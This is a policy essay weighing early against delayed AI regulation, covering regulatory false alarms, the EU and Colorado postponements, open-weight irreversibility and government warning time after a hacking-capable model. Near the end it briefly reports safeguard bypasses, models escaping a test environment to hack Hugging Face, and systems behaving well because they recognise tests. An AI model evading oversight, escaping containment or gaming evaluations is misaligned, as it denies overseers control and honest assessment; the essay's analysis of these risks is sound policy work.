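| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest, but the damage was far smaller. From 1977 saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning because it caused tumours in rats, though by a process that does not seem to occur in people. Regulators also held back irradiating food to kill germs, and prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came.

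The swine flu case shows that acting on an alarm can be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. In early 1976 a soldier died of a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer sign appeared, in effect an if-then rule. Some officials reportedly rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long. The government suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, following reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among the vaccinated.

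Vaccination and the resulting lawsuits cost roughly $225 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published the count of four in a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, which drew a sharp reply from Cox (2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox objects that the article's criteria can label even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proof of cause. The later list gives this complaint some support, because it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the US Food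 and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

The 32 uncertain cases are a larger problem. If a quarter of them proved to be regulated but harmless, false alarms would triple from four to 12. Many may never be resolved, because harmlessness is hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

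Their definition also excludes rules that are far too strict for a small but real risk, which is what most critics of nuclear regulation object to. They add that the American halt in nuclear construction would not count anyway, because no law formally imposed it. By that reasoning, a licensing system could make a technology too expensive to compete and still not be counted. The list also omits recombinant DNA, which arguably belongs on it.

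Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but they never counted missed dangers by the same method. They also suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". The swine flu programme ended within a year, but the saccharin warning lasted until 2000, and about 15 years passed before irradiation received new approvals.

Their result still has some weight because many of the 88 cases came from books written to expose needless scares, which should contain the best examples. If only four of the cases hold up, or even 12, those books are a poor guide to how often regulators go wrong.

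### Why a better count would not settle the question

According to the National Academies' summary of Page (1978), choosing a standard of proof by expected cost requires four figures: the cost of a missed danger, the cost of a false alarm, and the probability of each. Histories of famous cases supply some of the costs but cannot supply the probabilities, because nobody has a full list of the warnings governments received or the rules they considered.

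The costs are also incomplete, because the harm that a successful rule prevents cannot be observed directly. Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites an estimate that controls on ozone-destroying chemicals from 1987 prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. That figure comes from modelling a world without the controls, and nobody can identify the people who were spared. A prevented disaster can even look like a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 alleged false alarms includes the destruction of the ozone layer, because one book had dismissed the danger.

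The loss from products that never appear is even harder to estimate. Because irradiation already existed, the US Department of Agriculture could estimate that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, but there is no comparable estimate for a medicine that nobody tried to make.

Even visible deaths can be attributed to either early or late rules. Deaths from coal smoke count against nuclear regulation if reactors would have replaced the coal, and equally against governments that were slow to require filters on coal plants. Someone who adds up the harm from early and late rules may therefore count the same deaths twice.

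The choice of cases also distorts the picture. The political scientist David Vogel compared prominent American and European rules and concluded that Europe had become the stricter of the two around 1990. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested that idea on 100 risks drawn at random from a list of 2,878, which they had compiled from nearly 12,000 mentions in 252 sources. They scored how strictly each side regulated each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004.

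They found no significant difference over the whole period and only a modest shift towards Europe after 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) report in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that the two sides swapped positions on just 5% of the sampled risks. They argue that researchers who study only the best-known cases wrongly treat those cases as representative, and that readers accept the result because it fits what they already believed.

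Hammitt and colleagues needed about two years and a team of assistants to measure only how strict the rules were. Researchers could use the same method to ask whether the rules were right, by drawing old warnings at random and tracing what became of each. That would be much better than trading individual examples such as asbestos and saccharin, but it would still miss the inventions that never happened. It would also give the odds for a mixture of chemicals, foods and machines, so a legislator would have to decide how closely frontier AI resembles any of them.

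## Which is harder to undo, an AI rule or a deployed AI system

The two-period example depends heavily on ρ, the probability that legislators cannot repeal an unneeded mandate, and η, the probability that harm continues whatever the government does later. Older technologies are only a rough guide to either probability for AI. Since 2024, however, the European Union and Colorado have passed AI laws and then changed them, while companies have released models that nobody can take back.

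### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about three years after the first draft. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers (Annex III) and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Providers have to manage the risks of these systems, document how they work and show that they meet the requirements before selling them.

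In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have delayed the duties. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they would have begun only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready. Providers would then have had six more months for the listed uses and 12 for products. The duties would have taken effect by a final date even if the standards were never ready. This was a kind of if-then rule whose trigger the Commission controlled.

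The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. They adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) less than eight months after the proposal, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

| Duties | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
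| Colorado, 2024 Act | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | Repealed |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

EU legislators postponed the duties because the standards were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce them, not because legislators thought the duties were unnecessary. They had learned little about the danger from AI, only that their own preparations were behind. Those delays support Winter and Bullock's claim that institutions take years to build. The duties will still start in December 2027 unless legislators vote again.

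The same regulation made the AI Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators kept the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to a frontier AI law.

The postponement could leave some AI systems exempt well beyond 2027. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, and so is every further copy of the same model. A hiring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The extra sixteen months of sales will increase the number of exempt systems, and their makers will have a reason to avoid redesigning them.

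### What firms had already spent

Firms don't recover what they have already spent on compliance when a rule is postponed, but the official figures are forecasts of future costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) expected the duties for high-risk AI systems to cost providers at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It estimated that applying the duties without standards would raise these costs by 34%, so waiting for the standards would save €68 million to €204 million a year.

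The 34% comes from a survey with 44 responses, in which two-fifths of those answering the question on costs could not give a figure. The average is 34% if they count as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%, and the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Commission staff did not quantify the delay's downsides. They conceded that it could postpone the protection of fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the savings estimates for the Commission's wider package of digital reforms overly simplistic and one-sided.

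Many firms may have spent little on compliance. In *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, Bertuzzi (January 2026) reported that the proposed delay was slowing companies' investment in it. Consumer groups had warned the Commission that this could happen. A postponement favours firms that had not prepared over those that had, so more firms may put off preparing for the next deadline. Less preparation makes the rule cheaper to abandon but also less likely to protect anyone on its first day.

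The EU's AI literacy duty is a small test of whether legislators can undo a rule that already applies. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. The European Commission estimated that complying cost each of about 222,750 companies up to €1,000 a year. At that rate, they could have spent a total of €330 million before the duty changed in July 2026.

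The Commission wanted to remove the duty from companies and have governments encourage training instead. Legislators weakened the duty within 18 months of its start but would not remove it, even though it was fairly light. Companies must still support training, but they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, and required the companies using them to take steps against discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", and that attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed. The state then delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026)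 reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead.

The legislature then acted within two weeks. A replacement bill entered the Senate on 1 May, passed 34 to 1 there and 57 to 6 in the House, and became law on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Colorado's new law largely replaces a mandate with notice requirements and individual rights. From January 2027, developers must document their systems, and companies that use them must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets an adverse decision can correct false data and ask a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any fixable violation before suing.

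The new date may not hold either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and their start, or else a grace period or staged dates. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. The October draft rules kept the January date, and in *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to start then.

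Zweifel-Keegan describes the 2024 Act as "never implemented". Colorado therefore repealed it without any experience of whether it reduced discrimination or what it cost.

### Postponement and repeal

Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". The EU and Colorado legislatures changed the main duties in their laws before anyone had to comply, so those cases don't show that a rule already in force is easy to undo. In the example, ρ describes a mandate that has already been in force for a period. By then an agency has staff to enforce it, companies have paid to comply and may like the way it burdens smaller rivals, and the public may expect its protection.

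Once in effect, rules in other fields have lasted for very different lengths of time. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA in less than three years, while the warning label on saccharin lasted for 23. No legislature has yet enforced a mandate on frontier AI and then tried to repeal it. Events since 2024 are therefore weak evidence that legislators can repeal AI rules, though they are good evidence that legislators can postpone them.

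Easy repeal also has a cost that ρ leaves out. Legislators in both places changed their laws after strong complaints from business, before they could know whether the duties would have prevented serious harm. They might do the same to a mandate that people need. Let s be the chance that legislators suspend the mandate in the second period even though AI has proved dangerous. Society then suffers a harm of 100 instead of paying 30 for the mandate, and since AI is dangerous with probability 0.2, the expected cost of acting now becomes

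36 + 24ρ + 14s

If an unneeded mandate is certain to be repealable but s is above 0.29, waiting is better even if the harm is certain to last. Supporters of early action therefore need a legislature that will drop a useless rule and keep a useful one under pressure. Neither Colorado nor the EU has yet shown that it can tell a useful rule from a useless one, because the duties have not yet operated in either jurisdiction.

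### The moratorium on state laws

Legislation can also make inaction hard to undo. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would not have put a federal rule in their place. A state that discovered a serious danger during those ten years would have had to persuade Congress to act.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the idea, but Leicht thinks the fight was closer than that vote suggests. He thinks opponents struggled partly because they could not say what broad set of AI laws they wanted instead.

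### Weights, servers and dependence

How hard it is to undo a deployed AI system depends first on how the company released it. A recall of published weights would have to reach every copy. If 10,000 people download the files and a recall reaches 99.9% of them, ten people still have copies, and any of them can share the files again. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Most users eventually move to newer models, so an ordinary fault in an old one matters less each year, but a dangerous ability remains a risk because people who want it have no reason to switch.

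Even so, η can be well below 1 for a model that will exist forever if other barriers are reliable, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack.

A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as the 18-day shutdown of two leading American models showed. Withdrawal stops new use but does not undo earlier harm. It may also gain less time than it seems to, because open models trail the best closed ones by only months.

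The EU's new ban on sexual images allows for this difference. When people get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A provider that keeps control of its system can look for misuse and report it.

Dependence builds up more slowly and has no obvious point of no return. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, though some items were unrelated to AI. A rule that put 1% of that total at risk would threaten $30 billion, more than 40 times the Commission's highest forecast of what the high-risk duties would cost providers in a year. The companies therefore have much stronger reasons to resist a broad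 limit on AI than paperwork.

The spending ties them to AI in general more than to any one model. Leicht points out that advanced chips have so many uses that nobody can tell by looking at a cluster what it will run tomorrow. If a regulator withdrew a dangerous model, its owner could run a safer one in the same data center. A limit on the total scale of AI would leave data centers empty, and each year of construction would make it harder to impose. By Collingridge's test of flexibility, the industry can change models fairly easily but cannot easily shrink.

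Customers' dependence is harder to measure. It can make a late mandate more expensive even if the harm itself is easy to stop. In the example, a mandate costs 30 in the second period. If hospitals and banks have come to rely on the models by then, it might cost 60, and the expected cost of waiting would rise from 26 to 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32. An early mandate that is certain to be repealable costs 36, so dependence alone would have to raise the cost of the late mandate above 80, nearly three times the original figure, to make acting early cheaper.

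It is unknown whether dependence on AI makes withdrawal that much harder. A survey of what businesses did during the 18-day outage would help. If most switched to another supplier within a day, withdrawing a single model causes little disruption. But customers could switch because other models were still running, so the survey would not show what happens when a rule restricts all models.

### Comparing them harm by harm

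If a model gives untrained people expert help with a pathogen, publishing its weights is plainly harder to undo than a rule that delays publication until tests are complete. The regulator can lift the restriction the next day, and the company can then publish, but no later decision can reverse a release. Outside researchers lose some months with the model during the delay, but that loss is small compared with an epidemic. The comparison holds only for a narrow restriction and gives little support for halting development.

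Sexual images made without consent belong in the same group. A victim cannot retrieve every copy, and the European Union regulation describes the psychological harm as potentially lasting. The ban leaves other image generation lawful, so society would lose little if the ban proved too strict.

For help with cyberattacks, there is not enough evidence to say whether the harm is harder to undo than a rule. The weights of a model that finds software flaws are just as permanent, but defenders can use the same model to find and fix those flaws. Each flaw then becomes less dangerous as people install the fix. However, many old devices never get fixed, and η depends on how many of them run something important.

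A hosted hiring or lending system that discriminates is usually easier to undo than an AI rule. An employer can switch off a biased system as soon as someone finds the bias, and rights like those in Colorado's new law let a rejected applicant ask for another decision. Some losses remain, such as months without wages, and people who never learn that they were treated unfairly get nothing back. Still, a company can normally replace the software faster than a legislature can rewrite a detailed technical mandate. This makes a good case for delaying such a mandate for this kind of harm, provided someone checks the system's decisions in the meantime.

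A broad halt to AI development could also be harder to undo than many of the faults it was meant to prevent. Congress could repeal it in a day, but that would not help patients who had died waiting for a treatment, and research teams that had broken up might take years to rebuild. America's nuclear industry had the same trouble rebuilding after its licensing rules were simplified. In such cases ρ understates the problem, because it measures only whether the law can be repealed, not whether repeal would reverse its effects.

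For schools and jobs, evidence is lacking on how hard it is to undo either a deployed AI system or a rule against one. A school can cancel its chatbot subscription, but it may be unable to give students the habits they would have formed without the chatbot. If a rule kept the chatbot out, students might miss years of useful tutoring. Schools have had these tools for only a few years, which is too short a time to measure either loss.

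Loss of control is the hardest case to judge because it could be very easy or nearly impossible to undo. If a dangerous system is still on its developer's servers, the developer can shut it down. If it has copied itself elsewhere, it is like a model with published weights, except that nobody may know where the copies are. η for this danger depends mostly on whether a system could keep itself running outside a test environment for months while people tried to remove it, and the Hugging Face hack did not show whether one could.

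## How much warning governments get and how fast they act

A government that cannot undo a harm has to prevent it, so it needs evidence of the danger early enough to act. Warning time is the interval between clear evidence of a danger and the point when a rule can no longer prevent the harm. Response time is how long a government takes to write a rule, bring it into force and become able to enforce it. When Ball wrote in 2024 that there would be time to update policy if models proved dangerous, he was predicting that warning time would be longer than response time.

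Hacking is the clearest test of that prediction so far, because a leading company announced on a known date that its model had a dangerous level of ability, and independent groups have since measured how quickly other models are catching up.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan a general release. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

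By 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access to such abilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards block requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model. The safeguards also block many harmless requests. The release does not quite contradict the earlier statement, which was about letting the public use the hacking skills safely, because Fable 5 withholds those skills. Still, an official who took the earlier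 statement to mean that a public release was far off would have had seven days to prepare.

### How long others take to catch up

A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, so a capability becomes impossible to withdraw only when somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

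In the summer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network attack it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

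If open-weight models also took six to seven months to match Mythos Preview, an equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026. Epoch's October figure does not show whether one had arrived, because six to seven months before its publication falls between mid-March and mid-April, a range that includes the date of Anthropic's announcement.

The wait could also be longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. If open developers had the usual lag and also had to make up the seven-month jump at the old pace, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in May or June 2027.

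Anthropic made a similar forecast on 2 June. It expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months, or eight to 14 months after the April announcement. Warning time from April was therefore probably between six and 14 months.

However, attackers may not need a full equivalent. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An open model had therefore gained part of the dangerous capability in less than seven months.

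### When the evidence became clear

Starting dates other than April are also reasonable. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

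Sceptics also had some reason to think that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models. Epoch published its review on 11 June, two days after Fable 5 came out. A government that waited for evidence that clear had two months less warning, which left it with four to 12 months.

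A more attentive government could have started sooner. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. But institutions often miss a steady exponential trend. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that growth in solar power would level off or reverse, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

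### How long laws take

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about 44 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act had been in force for the last 24 of those months. Counting from the Commission's proposal of the Act on 21 April 2021 gives 63 months, but that overstates the response time because the first draft had no rules for such models.

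The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission would not be able to enforce them for almost four more months. It negotiated instead, and on 1 June it confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

California was faster. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it and 15 months after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 12 months after it was signed.

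The time between signature and enforcement matters because an alarm can speed up a vote more easily than hiring, standards and compliance. If legislators had passed a new law on the day of the Mythos announcement, a three-month delay like California's would have been shorter than the warning time. New York's 12 months would have been shorter only on the longer estimates of the warning time, and Europe's 24 months would have exceeded all of them. California's delay was probably so short because SB 53 mostly requires documents that leading developers were already publishing. A mandate that depended on new safety tests would take longer to apply.

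### What Washington did

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could show the government their models before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the government would get up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners did. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

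The framework relies on incentives. Developers do not have to take part, and they can release a model without the government's approval, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Conner nonetheless calls the framework de facto licensing. As of October, the administration had still not published it.

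The government moved quickly partly because some preparation was already in place. A security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine says that CAISI, the federal testing body, already had voluntary agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. But in January 2025 Trump had revoked a Biden-era requirement that PPC Land considers structurally very close to the new review. If he had kept it, the government would have had a binding version of the review before the danger appeared.

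Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December, eight months after the announcement.

### Emergency powers

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

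Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same code. A senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

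The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

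The episode shows that a government can act within days, but it is weaker evidence that a government can act well that quickly. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials shut down a product worldwide over something older models could already do. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

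Emergency powers also work fastest on models that run on their developers' own servers, where they are least needed. An American company can shut down such a model the day it receives an order, but the US government cannot recall weights that a Chinese company has published.

### Comparing the intervals

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced to Fable 5 released | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 2 months |
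| Lag of open-weight models in hacking (AISI) | Summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lag of open-weight models in hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Mythos Preview announced to many rivals having similar models (Anthropic's forecast) | 7 April 2026 to between December 2026 and June 2027 | 8–14 months |
| EU AI Act proposed to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 to 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
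| SB 1047 vetoed to SB 53 in effect | 29 September 2024 to 1 January 2026 | 15 months |
| RAISE Act signed to in effect | December 2025 to 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
| Mythos Preview announced to executive order signed | 7 April to 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Fable 5 released to export controls imposed | 9 to 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| Mythos Preview announced to a federal law on frontier AI | From 7 April 2026 | None after 8 months |

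To have a law in effect by October or November 2026, a legislature working at California's pace would have had to start in July or August 2025. Even under the longest forecast, which puts widespread Mythos-class models in June 2027, it would have had to start in March 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement.

Ball could fairly object that neither California nor the EU was responding to a proven danger, and that alarmed legislators would move faster. Legislatures can act quickly, as when Colorado replaced its AI law in two weeks and the EU postponed its high-risk duties in less than eight months. But both were easing burdens that businesses had complained about, whereas a new mandate would have to pass despite objections from some of the same businesses. Congress's record since April is a better test of Ball's view, though an imperfect one, because members may have thought that the president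 was already dealing with the matter.

### Ball's three conditions

Ball argued that waiting to regulate would leave too little time only if models jumped from nearly harmless to capable of catastrophe, nobody controlled access to them, and officials stayed indifferent for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

The models before Mythos Preview were already useful to attackers, so it was a smaller jump than Ball described. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it fits the trend once you account for the time since earlier models and developers' renewed ability to build larger ones. He also thinks it crossed the threshold at which hacking ability becomes frightening. If he is right about both, a leap matters less than Ball supposed, because steady progress can also take a model past a dangerous threshold between one release and the next.

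Anthropic has mostly kept control over access to its models, as Ball expected of closed developers. It limited its strongest hacking model to selected partners, and the one bypass that alarmed the government seems to have been minor. Open developers have been less cautious than Ball predicted. He thought it unlikely that those such as Meta would publish dangerous models soon after closed rivals built them. By 2026 the open models that worried testers most came from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

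In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That conclusion may have been slightly early, because CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

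This failure of control does not by itself support an early American mandate, because a US licensing law would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing its weights in China. When weights are published abroad, the useful things governments can do during the warning time are to speed up software repairs and get good tools to defenders.

The belief that Washington would be indifferent turned out to be wrong, as Ball had expected. Officials acted within weeks, and then within days. The export controls fit Ball's account of how the federal government responds to threats fairly well. He had conceded in Hyperdimensional that it struggles with slow crises such as the national debt, but wrote that when it feels threatened "it tends to lash out aggressively".

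However, Ball's test is too easy for governments to pass. A government can pay close attention and still have no binding rule when it needs one, as was the case in Washington for most of 2026. The third belief should be that no effective rule will exist in time, which is much more plausible than complete indifference. Raising the probability of the third belief from 40% to 80% in the earlier example doubles the chance that all three are true, from 6.4% to 12.8%.

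### Restraint that nobody required

Supporters of waiting can still point to a good outcome. The developer noticed the danger and warned the public, and its partners used the time to fix flaws in software that billions of people depend on. The government reacted without a new statute. No catastrophe followed, even after OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which had come close to the early version of Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks.

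Supporters of early action can reply that one company's decision created most of the warning time. No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview or tell the public what the model could do. If the company had published the weights in April, there would have been no warning time. Restraint is also easier for a company with a comfortable lead than for one whose closest rival is a few weeks behind. After the export controls, Anthropic itself wrote that the rules for such releases should become "strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers.

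A single good outcome is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If releasing such a model carelessly had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, nine in ten careless releases would still not cause one. The record is better evidence of how governments and companies behave than of how dangerous the models were. It seems to me that the voluntary response was fast enough to be useful, and that a statute drafted after the announcement would very probably have come too late.

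### Biology and loss of control

Warning time for hacking may be a poor guide to other dangers. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, which is why Ball thought the risk somewhat overrated. Governments could still tighten controls on DNA orders after a dangerous model had spread, so rules might keep working for longer than they do against hacking.

Other features of biology would shorten the warning. Testers can prove that an exploit works by running it on their own computer, but they cannot ethically let someone finish making a pathogen to prove that a model helps. They have to rely on partial tests, which leave more room for dispute about whether the evidence is clear. Defenders are also slower, since a company can send out a software fix in days but a new vaccine takes months at best. Open models may lag closed ones by no more in biology than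 in hacking. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both, and Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability at four months.

Governments could get a long warning before a loss of control if weaker systems visibly misbehave first. One such sign came in the summer of 2026, when models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, causing harm that society could bear.

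But neither of the delays that helped with hacking would apply. The danger begins inside the developer's laboratory, so it can arise even if the developer restricts the release and nobody else catches up. A capable system might also behave well in tests because it recognises them, in which case the first clear evidence could be its escape. Any warning would then depend on the company noticing in time and telling somebody, and California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's threshold for a report.
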